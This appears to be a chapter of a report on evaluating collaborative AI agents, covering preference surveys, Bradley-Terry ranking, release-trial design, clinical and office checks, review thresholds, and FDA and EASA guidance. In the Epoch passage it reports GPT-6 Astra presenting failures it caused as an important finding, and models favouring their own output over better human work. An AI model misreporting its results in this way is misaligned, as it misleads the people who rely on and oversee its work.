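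Predictability may be part of the explanation. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 130 students generally rated the researchers' own agent, COLE, above its rivals. In one ring-shaped kitchen, however, a rival called MEP got slightly better scores and ratings. MEP always moved counterclockwise, so people could easily plan around it. Li, Zhang and colleagues call the resulting opinions misconceptions, because MEP was not really adapting to its partner. But a partner that is easy to plan around has a real advantage for the person, and a developer would be wrong to dismiss it.

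In Sheng and Paleja's 2026 experiment, the agent with the better scores also tended to get the better ratings. The gap between score and preference therefore appears with some agents but not others, so a developer has to measure both. Nearly all of this evidence comes from short games, so it provides little information about how large the gap is in professional work.

### What to ask, whom to ask and when

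A person may have separate preferences about the result, the way of working, and who does which part. Suppose a planner writes a report with an agent. She may like the report, resent the agent for rewriting her paragraphs without asking, and wish it had left the conclusions to her. A single question about satisfaction would combine these views, so the developer would not know what to change.

| Method | Example | Strength | Weakness |
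|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two partners | "Which agent did you prefer playing with?" | Easy to answer and to analyse | Both agents may be bad |
| Rating scale | Agreement from 1 to 7 with "I understand the agent's intentions" | Separates different aspects of the work | People use the same scale differently |
| Ranking | Putting four agents in order | Compares several agents at once | People forget the earlier ones |
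| Interview | "When did you stop relying on it?" | Uncovers reasons and unexpected problems | Slow, and hard to summarise |
| Behaviour | Choosing the agent again, or overriding it | Records what people do, not what they say | Habit or a lack of alternatives may explain it |

The 2021 Hanabi questionnaire is a useful starting point. After each game, players saw twelve statements in random order, some favourable and some unfavourable, so a person who agreed with everything would contradict themselves. After the last game, they compared the two agents directly on eight points. The statements cover the result ("The team is playing well") and the way of working ("I feel comfortable playing with this agent"). Neither this questionnaire nor the shorter one that Li, Zhang and colleagues used covers who should have done what, so a developer would have to add a question such as "Which steps would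 you rather have done yourself?" A developer who wants tested questions could start with the scales in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which draw on data from 409 people in three studies.

Preference data should come from people who have worked with the agent themselves. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) examined the preferences of observers who judged teams of robots. The observers' impressions of a team's warmth and competence predicted their preferences far better than the team's completion time did (standardised coefficients of 0.74 for warmth, 0.92 for competence and 0.12 for time). Observers don't have to work with a slow partner, so their priorities may differ from a user's.

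When people are asked also affects their answers. Questions straight after a task capture details that people soon forget, while a comparison at the end makes them weigh one agent against another. The order of the agents should be random, because in the Hanabi study scores rose significantly between the first and second set of games, whichever agent came first.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 chat models, two at a time. Each message went to both models at once, so people judged two replies to the same message. Developers can't use this method for agents that act on a shared document, because the person's next step depends on what the agent has just done. They have to give each agent its own task instead.

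Some participants will click at random. To detect this, *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) included some pairs of page layouts in which one was good and the other was empty. Anyone who picks the empty layout is probably not paying attention.

Removing people because of their opinions is riskier. Li, Zhang and colleagues dropped 18 of their 148 questionnaires because they were incomplete or had zero for every answer. Someone who gives all zeros may have skipped the questions, or may be the most dissatisfied person in the trial. Developers should exclude people for failing a planted check rather than for disliking the agent.

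### The Bradley-Terry model

People find it easy to choose between two agents, but a developer who compares several needs to turn many such choices into a single scale. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each agent a strength, and the chance that a person prefers one agent to another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

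P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the strengths of agents A and B, and exp(a) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power a. Two agents of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The odds in favour of A are the chance that a person prefers A divided by the chance that they prefer B, which equals exp(a − b). The difference in strength, a − b, is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds.

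Suppose 100 people work with both agents and 70 of them prefer A. The best estimate of the difference is:

a − b = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85

Only the difference between a and b has meaning, so the analyst can set b to zero and a to 0.85. The standard error of this estimate is √(1/70 + 1/30), or about 0.22. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.28. Converted back into percentages, the interval runs from 60% to 78% of similar people preferring A. If the 100 choices came from only 20 people, the correct interval would be wider.

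The model becomes more useful, and easier to test, when there is a third agent. If 60% of people prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5. The model multiplies these by the odds for A over B, 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, and so predicts that 78% will prefer A to C. The developer can test this prediction by running the comparison. If most people in fact prefer C to A, the preferences form a cycle and no set of strengths can describe them. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites substantial evidence that preferences between language models often form such cycles.

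Even when preferences don't form a circle, an option that beats every other option may not rank first. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that a Bradley-Terry fit puts options in the same order as the Borda rule, an old voting method. When people compare every pair equally often, that is the order of the options' average win rates. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A beats both of the others but averages 55%, while B averages 67.5% (45% against A and 90% against C) and ranks first. Khalaf and colleagues add that entering a duplicate of one agent can also change the order of the rest. Developers should therefore publish the result of every pairing next to the ranking.

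Some people will have no preference, and forcing them to choose adds noise. Petrova and colleagues therefore used an extended version of the statistical model that allows ties. People declared a tie 10% of the time when asked which AI model was better overall, and 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety. A typical conversation had only six turns, which is probably too few for most people to judge whether they can trust an AI model.

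### When groups disagree

The 100 people in the example might come from two departments. In the larger one, 64 of 80 people prefer A, which gives a strength difference of ln(64/16), or 1.39. In the smaller one, only 6 of 20 do, which gives ln(6/14), or −0.85. Someone who saw only the combined figure of 70% would not know that the smaller department prefers B as strongly as the whole group prefers A.

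The small department's result is also the least certain. With 20 people, the 95% interval for the share who prefer A runs from about 15% to 52%, which barely includes an even split. The developer can be confident that the two departments differ, because the difference is 50 percentage points, with an interval from 28 to 72, but needs more people from the smaller one to be sure that it prefers B.

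What to do next depends on the rule for combining preferences, and reasonable rules give different answers:

| Rule | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| Count everyone equally | A, with 70% |
| Count each department equally | A, with 55% |
| Weight departments by their share of future users | A if the first department supplies more than 40% of users, otherwise B |
| Pick the agent whose support in its worst department is highest | A, with 30% against 20% for B |
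| Require a majority in every department | Neither agent |
| Assign agents by chance so as to protect the worst-served department | A for 60% of people and B for 40% |
| Give each department the agent it prefers | A for the first, B for the second; 78 of the 100 get their choice |

A rule meant to protect the worse-served department still selects A, because A would leave 70% of the smaller department with an agent they like less, while B would do the same to 80% of the larger one. The rule does not account for how many people are in each department or how much they mind.

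Khalaf and colleagues propose a "robust lottery", which assigns agents by chance. It selects the mixture that does best in the least favourable group, against whichever agent that group likes most. In the example, if everyone is given A, only 30% of the smaller department gets the agent it prefers. With the 60:40 mixture, each department would prefer its assigned agent to its favourite alternative 38% of the time, counting a draw as half. When Khalaf and colleagues divided votes from LMArena, a public website for comparing models, by the language of the request, the ordinary lottery selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version selected a mixture of four models. A mixed result is a good argument for offering more than one agent, even though few employers would want to assign software to colleagues at random.

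Real groups differ in this way. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. The researchers estimated these differences with a hierarchical statistical model, to avoid relying too heavily on small samples. It gives each AI model an overall strength and an adjustment for each group, and the adjustments stay small unless the data support larger ones. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) takes a similar approach to individual clinicians, so that the average does not hide one person's habits.

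A larger pooled sample would not solve the problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that enough comparisons will recover users' underlying preferences when everyone shares the same ones. There is no such simple guarantee for a mixture of users, because each answer comes from one of several sets of preferences and the pooled data do not identify which.

Who provides the ratings can matter as much as the rule used to combine them. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found that models trained on ratings from a representative panel ranked above models trained on ratings from everyone who volunteered. The researchers ranked the models by six methods, including Borda and Bradley-Terry, and using several methods is sensible in a release trial too. If every method ranks the same agent first, the developer need not argue about which method is fairest.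 If the results differ, someone accountable has to choose a method and give reasons, preferably before seeing which agent each method ranks first.

### Preferences that appear or change during the work

People often don't know what they want before they start, though the examples so far have assumed that they do. The benchmark *ACCORD* (August 2026) tests how agents cope with this in 100 online shopping tasks and 100 travel bookings, covering four kinds of preference. The table shows the share of each kind that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model tested, satisfied in the tasks it finished. Some flexible preferences could receive partial credit.

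| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification: a firm requirement the user has not mentioned | A shoe size | 80% | 88% |
| Soft underspecification: an unmentioned wish on which the user will bend | A king-size room | 93% | 93% |
| Unachievable: a wish that nothing available can meet | A flavour that is out of stock | 82% | 61% |
| Triggered: a wish that forms only when the user learns of an option | Carbon-fibre plates in a running shoe | 23% | 65% |

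Only the last two involve a real change of mind. An agent can ask for a shoe size the person hasn't mentioned, but when a preference doesn't exist yet, the agent has to show the person something that might prompt it. The benchmark paper describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind in both domains. The results clearly support this for shopping, but in travel the strongest model did slightly worse on unachievable preferences.

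An outcome is perfect if the agent finishes the task and satisfies every preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved this in 26% to 29% of the shopping tasks and 19% to 21% of the travel tasks, depending on the prompt, and the other four models did worse. The standard is severe because a travel task has about 11 preferences, and an agent with an independent 80% chance of satisfying each would satisfy all 11 only 9% of the time. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe the best agents of December 2026.

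A further experiment used a prompt that required the agent to decide before every step whether it was unsure what the user wanted, and to ask if it was. The stronger models hardly changed their behaviour. The weakest, Llama 3.1, asked so many questions that it finished only 22.5% of the travel tasks, down from 95.7%. Telling an agent to check with its user is evidently not enough to make it ask the right questions.

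GPT-5.1 simulated the users, following instructions on what to reveal and when. A second program checked each reply against those instructions and requested a new one if it broke them. In tests of individual replies, the simulated user responded correctly well over 90% of the time overall. But when an agent mentioned the feature that should have triggered a new preference, the user expressed that preference only 78% of the time in shopping and 75% in travel. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the agents' failures with triggered preferences. Real people may also behave in ways that the four kinds do not cover.

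The benchmark implies that high satisfaction at the end of a task does not prove that the agent served the person well. For example, a runner who never hears about carbon-fibre plates may give full marks to an agent that failed to mention them. A trial can address this by asking people what they want before they begin, recording what changes as they work, and showing them at the end the main options the agent found but left out. If many people then change their rating, the agent is deciding too much on their behalf.

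### Can stated preferences decide anything?

Answers like these may be too unreliable to settle a release decision. People judge a partner partly by the outcome. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), players who won with an AI teammate rated their trust in it at 3.36 on average, compared with 2.44 among those who lost or drew. That comparison rests on only 21 games, and a partner who helps you win may deserve more trust. But Petrova and colleagues also cite research in which people giving feedback gave too little weight to factual errors and favoured an assertive tone. People may prefer an agent that flatters them or makes their decisions for them. In the customer-service study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people called most of the failed conversations successful.

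This evidence is a strong reason not to treat popularity as a measure of quality. It is a much weaker reason to ignore what people want, because it applies to some kinds of preference more than others. If a planner says that the agent's figures are correct, an expert can check them and may find that she is wrong. But if she says that she wants to write the conclusions herself, no expert can show that she is mistaken about what she wants, though her employer may have other grounds to refuse.

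Ratings can reflect something the scores do not measure, so a low correlation between the two does not show that the ratings are noise. In the Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) study, for example, players preferred one of two equally productive agents. Strouse and colleagues then looked for causes in the recordings of play. They found that FCP agents moved around more than the others in most kitchens and divided their use of two cooking pots much as people did. Several players had commented on partners that got stuck in their way.

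A developer can also test how reliable the preference data is. They can ask some people to repeat a comparison with the agents in the opposite order, to see how often they contradict themselves. Comparing stated preferences with later choices shows whether people act on what they say. Independent reviewers can grade the finished work without knowing which agent helped to produce it. Behavioural data needs checking too, because people may keep using an agent out of habit or approve its actions without reading them.

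When the measures still conflict, evaluators should be able to stop a release because of preference data, but never approve one on that data alone. If people dislike an agent that performs well, they may stop cooperating with it, as some of the Hanabi players did, and the good performance will not last. If they like an agent that makes serious mistakes, their approval makes the mistakes harder to catch.

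### A protocol for a release trial

Suppose a company wants to replace the agent that helps its staff write planning reports. It could run the following six-week trial. The numbers are judgments, which the company should adapt to its own case and write down before the trial begins.

The company recruits 170 people who will use the agent in their jobs, 85 from each of two groups that it expects to disagree, such as experienced and new staff. A trial with 85 people has about an 80% chance of distinguishing a 65:35 preference from an even split. If new staff are only a fifth of the workforce, they will be over-represented in the sample, so the company reports each group separately and weights the combined figure to match the workforce. It invites extra people to allow for those who drop out.

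Everyone works with the old agent for two weeks and the new one for two weeks, in random order and on reports of similar difficulty. Then, for a final two weeks, they choose each morning between the old agent, the new agent and neither, with no default. This final period matters because early enthusiasm may fade and people may learn to get more out of an agent they disliked at first.

Before each report, participants list what they want from it. Afterwards they rate the result, the working process and how the work was divided, and see the main options that the agent did not mention. At the end of weeks four and six, they say which agent they would keep, or "neither". The company interviews about 20 people, including some who stopped using the new agent. Reviewers grade the reports without knowing which agent was involved, and the software records how often people override or undo the agent's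 work.

Four results should block or limit the release:

- Most people in either group would rather work with neither agent, and the confidence interval excludes an even split. With 85 people, that means 52 or more. The company should then not release the new agent to that group.
- People prefer the new agent, but the reviewers find more serious errors in the reports written with it. The release should wait until the company has fixed the cause, however popular the agent is.
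- One group prefers the new agent and the other clearly prefers the old one. The company can release the new agent to the first group and let the second keep what it has.
- Support drops sharply between weeks four and six, or many more people leave while using the new agent than while using the old one. The company should delay the release and find out why, and should count those who left as dissatisfied unless they say otherwise.

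## Checks that depend on the field of work

A domain-specific check is a test built from the hazards, rules and professional standards of one field. In the trial of planning agents, the reviewers had to recognise a serious error in a planning report. An outsider might mark down a clumsy sentence and miss a flood map from the wrong year. Regulators in medicine and aviation have begun to describe domain-specific checks for human-AI teams. Most offices have no such regulator, so the employer has to set the standard.

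### From the job to the test

Suppose a hospital wants its outpatient clinics to use a clinical assistant like the one described earlier, which prepares a doctor's orders during the consultation. The details are invented, but the steps would be much the same in other fields.

The hospital starts by defining the assistant's intended use and its users. The assistant will serve adult outpatients and will not prescribe chemotherapy. Its users include a consultant with thirty years' experience, a junior doctor in their second week, and a temporary doctor who has never seen it. Pharmacists, nurses and radiographers may never talk to the assistant, but they act on its orders, so the definition has to include them.

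Next, the hospital lists the hazards with the people who do the work. Each profession sees different ones:

| Hazard | Who might raise it | Could it cause serious harm? | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant proposes a scan with contrast dye for a patient whose kidneys are failing | Radiographer | Yes | The latest kidney result is in a scanned letter |
| It prepares an order on the previous patient's record | Clinic nurse | Yes | The doctor changes patients in the middle of a conversation |
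| It restores a dose that the doctor has corrected | Junior doctor | Yes | The doctor corrects the dose, then asks for an unrelated change |
| It gives way to a doctor who is wrong | Pharmacist | Yes | A hurried doctor insists on a drug to which the patient is allergic |
| It orders a blood test that the patient had last week | Laboratory staff | Rarely | The earlier result came from another hospital |

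The assistant can restore the dose or give in to a mistaken doctor only because it collaborates. A test that compared its first draft with an expert's answer would miss both.

Experts can do much of their work at this stage. In *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026), experts supply the background, the scoring rules and any specialised traps, and a program then pressures the agent over many turns. Strong agents in customer support, medical triage, privacy and programming tended to fail on particular measures or at particular turns rather than everywhere, which is a good reason to test hazards one at a time. Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the system, and language models do the scoring. A hospital could use such a program to search for failures, but clinicians should judge the serious ones.

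The hospital then marks the tasks in which an error could do serious harm. The risk depends partly on who handles the order afterwards. A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose before the patient collects the tablets, but a clinic can give an injection within minutes of the order. The repeated blood test is a nuisance, and ordinary sampling will show how often it happens.

Before testing begins, the hospital writes down what counts as a pass. For allergies, the rule might be that in 300 sessions where the patient has a recorded drug allergy, no doctor signs an order for that drug. For routine quality, it might be that orders prepared with the assistant need correction no more than two percentage points more often than orders that doctors prepare alone. The hospital keeps these results separate because a faster clinic does not make up for an allergic reaction. Both rules apply to the orders that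 the doctor and the assistant produce together. If the assistant proposes the wrong drug and the doctor removes it, the team passes, but the hospital should still record the near miss.

Experts then grade the orders without knowing which ones involved the assistant. Two of them should grade the same sample independently, because a pass mark means little if graders disagree about what a failure is. Suppose two pharmacists each grade 200 orders. Both accept 170, both reject 12, and they disagree on 18, with each rejecting nine that the other accepts. They agree on 91% of the orders, which sounds excellent. But each accepts nearly 90% of orders, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

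κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each pharmacist accepted 179 of the 200 orders, or 89.5%. If their decisions were unrelated, they would agree 0.895² + 0.105² = 81.2% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.910 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 30 orders that at least one pharmacist rejected, both rejected only 12. The hospital should have them discuss the disputed orders, rewrite the grading rules and grade a fresh sample before relying on their verdicts.

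Finally, the hospital releases the assistant in stages. At first it runs on real records, but doctors don't see its drafts. This tests how well it handles missing results and scanned letters, but not how doctors respond to it. One clinic then uses it while a pharmacist checks every order before it takes effect. If that goes well, other clinics join and the pharmacist checks only the riskier orders. The hospital decides in advance what would stop each stage and who has the authority to stop it.

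### What 300 sessions without a failure prove

If the assistant gets through 300 sessions without a serious failure, the hospital still cannot conclude that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

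(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, 300 sessions without a serious failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/300, or 1%. A hospital with 400 outpatient consultations a day could therefore still face up to four serious failures a day. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, it would need 3,000 sessions without a failure. If one serious failure occurs in 300 sessions, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need about 475 sessions in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1%.

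The limit assumes that the sessions are independent. Suppose 15 doctors complete 20 sessions each. A doctor who checks carelessly will do so repeatedly, so 20 sessions with one doctor provide less information than one session with each of 20 doctors. If the correlation between sessions with the same doctor is 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 300 sessions are then equivalent to about 103 independent ones, and the limit is nearly 3%. Running the same case 300 times would be even worse, because it would test only one case.

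A session also counts only if the failure could have happened in it. If one patient in 20 has an allergy that matters to the treatment, 300 ordinary sessions contain about 15 tests of the allergy hazard. If all 15 are clean, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is still 18%, so the hospital's allergy rule requires 300 sessions that each involve a recorded allergy. These sessions give a failure rate among patients with allergies, which the hospital has to multiply by the share of such patients to estimate how often failures would occur in the clinic.

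### Office work and the standard expected of employees

In an office, the obvious standard is the one the employer already applies to its staff. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used its own standard when its researchers gave six leading models 11 tasks in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment design. Each model received roughly the background a new employee would get, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

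In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch scored AI models' work on the criteria it would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Epoch tested newer models in November, again grading the work by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but the two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so an employer choosing between them on benchmarks would have missed the difference. The outcome also depends on the standard, as two Claude models analysed a data centre well enough to meet the lower one that Epoch would expect of a contractor.

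A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the job, because, as Hong and colleagues suggest, models may collect the easier points and miss the ones on which the work depends. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Even if most of the report was sound, a reader who believed that finding would have been badly misled. An employer who uses this kind of scoring sheet should therefore mark some points as essential, so that failing any one of them fails the task.

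Epoch's tasks do not represent all of its work. The researchers removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models already do well keeps the test difficult but also makes a result of no passes more likely.

The models worked alone, so the scores do not measure how well an Epoch researcher would do with one of them. In the November tests, Hong found that models tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work, so the researcher would probably have to watch for both habits. The second would be a particular problem in a teammate, which has to recognise when a colleague's version is better. A developer could test for it by putting a colleague's stronger draft in the shared folder and seeing whether the agent uses it.

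Clients who buy finished work apply a simpler standard: they either accept it or reject it. The Remote Labor Index uses this standard for freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the models may not account for the whole increase. Accept-or-reject judgments are easy for a manager to understand, but Epoch's detailed scores are more useful for deciding which parts of a job to leave with a person.

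### How much checking an agent needs

Epoch's test does not measure how much time people would have to spend checking an agent's work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for measuring this. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and its developers work mainly at the data company Scale AI. An organisation sets a reliability target, and READY searches rules for when a person should check the agent's work to find the cheapest one that meets it.

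The first test used desk work in a hospital. In each of 750 cases, an agent had to use a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For that question, the agent had to find the patient's normal kidney results, the time of the scan and the later results, and apply a clinical standard. It could answer yes, no, that data were missing, or that the case was medically ambiguous. It also gave its confidence as a percentage.

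The rule was that the organisation would accept an answer if the agent's confidence reached a certain threshold, and otherwise send the case to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues chose the threshold for each of 16 systems using half of the cases, then tested it on the other half without changing it. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of answers that the organisation accepts unchecked, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. For Claude Sonnet 5, c was 70.4% and a was about 84%. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%. The estimate is therefore 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86%.

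A system qualified if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for R was at least 76%. The table shows six of the systems. Their accuracy alone comes from the cases used to choose the threshold, and the other figures come from the held-out test cases.

| System | Accuracy alone | Cases for human review | Reliability with review | Lower confidence limit | Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it qualifies |
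|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Never qualifies |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review because its confidence was a poorer guide to when it was wrong. GLM-5.2 was as accurate as GPT-5.5 but did not qualify, because its estimate was barely above the target and the lower limit was below it. Gemini-3.1-Pro's stated confidence took only five different values, and no threshold worked until clinicians reviewed every case. It saved no review but still counts as one of the 15 systems that qualified.

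READY expresses these differences in money by adding the cost of running the agent to the cost of the reviews. If a run cost $1 and a review cost $30, the average audit would cost $9.88 with Sonnet 5 and $12.76 with GPT-5.4. Comparing systems at only one target can mislead, because a system that states few levels of confidence may have to exceed the target by a wide margin. Qwen-3.7-Plus was better than MiniMax-M3 at ranking its own answers, but it needed review of 61.9% of them, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest workable threshold gave a reliability of 87.4%. An organisation should compare the systems at several targets before choosing a system.

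Reliability of 76% would be far too low for the hospital assistant. Even at Sonnet 5's estimated 86%, about 144 of every 1,000 audits would be wrong, about 114 of them without a clinician's review. Raising the target to 85% would require people to review more than 90% of cases, whichever system they used. READY also counts every error equally unless the organisation adds a separate limit on serious ones, which the hospital audit lacked.

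The 90% accuracy for clinicians is the least certain number, because Chatrath and colleagues assumed it and no clinician reviewed the cases. The cases that reach a reviewer may be harder than average, and a reviewer who has just read the agent's answer may be inclined to agree with it. Chatrath and colleagues therefore report how accurate reviewers would have to be for each system to qualify. With the assumed 90%, 14 systems qualified without sending every case to a person. At 80%, 11 of them would still qualify, and at 70% only three would. An organisation that adopts the method should measure its own reviewers' accuracy before trusting the result.

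Applying READY to a collaborative agent would also take more work. In the audit, the agent finished before anyone saw its answer, so Chatrath and colleagues could try many thresholds on the same saved answers. When a person corrects an agent halfway through a task, the correction changes the rest of the task, so the developer has to test each checking rule with people, or with simulated partners good enough to stand in for them.

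Chatrath and colleagues also set out when a result no longer holds. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the organisation can recalculate from its existing records. If the model, its tools or the kind of case changes, it has to run the agent again. A hospital whose supplier updates the model every few weeks would therefore need a test it can afford to repeat.

### Medicine: testing the clinician and the AI together

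In 2021, medical device regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten principles for devices that use machine learning. One is that developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team rather than the model alone. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, included the same idea in its own principles in January 2025.

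That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published more detailed draft guidance. *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) summarises what the guidance would mean for human factors testing, which examines how people use a device and where they go wrong. Manufacturers would have to consider the risk that users misread the AI's output, rely on it too much or ignore it when it is right. They would then test whether the intended users can interpret the output and recognise when to question or override it. For a program that predicts sepsis, for example, they should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert and how certain its prediction is.

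The FDA also suggests that some manufacturers may need to compare the human-AI team with a person using a similar device without AI. This comparison would show whether the AI helps the person, but not whether there is synergy.

The guidance was still a draft when Henry and Forton described it in February 2026. The FDA's list of planned publications puts the final version in its lower-priority group, alongside guidance on human factors for medical devices generally. The FDA finished the human factors guidance at the end of May 2026, replacing a 2022 draft. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* that it had often been unclear which devices needed human factors testing, especially those that reach the market because they resemble an existing device. Al-Faruque (2026) adds in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors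 guidance* that the final human factors guidance contains more examples and more factors for judging how much information a manufacturer should submit. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but it indicates what the agency's reviewers will look for.

Human factors tests are small. Since 2016, the FDA has recommended at least 15 people from each user group. If all 15 complete a critical task safely, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. Such a test will almost certainly expose a fault that affects a third of users, such as a confusing screen, but it cannot show that an error is rare.

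Detecting changes in uncommon outcomes takes a trial on the scale of the Swedish mammography study. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on this trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, a program gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

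| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists with AI found more cancers and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial had shown 44% fewer readings with AI. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings matters most to patients, because these include the ones that screening missed. It was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the researchers' goal of showing that AI would not make the rate more than 20% worse, but the trial did not show that AI improved it, even with more than 100,000 women.

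The mammography program is a tool rather than a collaborative agent, but the study is a good model for testing such agents because Gommers and colleagues compared whole workflows and followed the women long enough to learn which cancers the radiologists had missed. They had no group in which the AI read scans alone, so their results cannot show synergy.

Conversation makes the team harder to predict. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain doctor-written descriptions of medical problems. They had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

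On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure. Some users left out important symptoms, and some overlooked a correct suggestion among several others. The models date from 2024, so the percentages do not describe the systems of December 2026, and the participants were acting out an illness. But a developer who had tested only the models would have missed the gap of 60 percentage points in naming a relevant condition. Tests of the hospital assistant should therefore include both hard cases and doctors who describe a case badly.

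### Aviation: cooperation and collaboration

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it shares work and authority with the person using it, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person to gather and analyse information | The person has full authority |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide | The person has full authority |
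| 2A, cooperation | Carries out decisions and actions under the person's direction | The person has full authority |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | The person has partial authority |
| 3A | Decides and acts within safeguards | The person steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | The AI acts alone |

In cooperation, the AI helps a person achieve the person's own goal, and the division of tasks is fixed in advance. In collaboration, the person and the AI work towards a shared goal, share an understanding of the situation and can reassign tasks as they work. EASA regards communication as essential to collaboration but less important to cooperation.

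Suppose a passenger falls ill and the flight has to divert. A 2A system takes the pilot's choice of airport, enters the route and flies it, reporting each step. A 2B system helps the pilot choose the airport. It might point out that the nearest airport has closed its longer runway, suggest a different airport, and offer to manage the route while the pilot speaks to the cabin crew. Tests of a 2A system can concentrate on whether it carries out instructions correctly and keeps the pilot informed, but a 2B system also needs to be tested in scenarios where its suggestion conflicts with the pilot's choice, or where the pilot leaves a task to the system while the system leaves it to the pilot.

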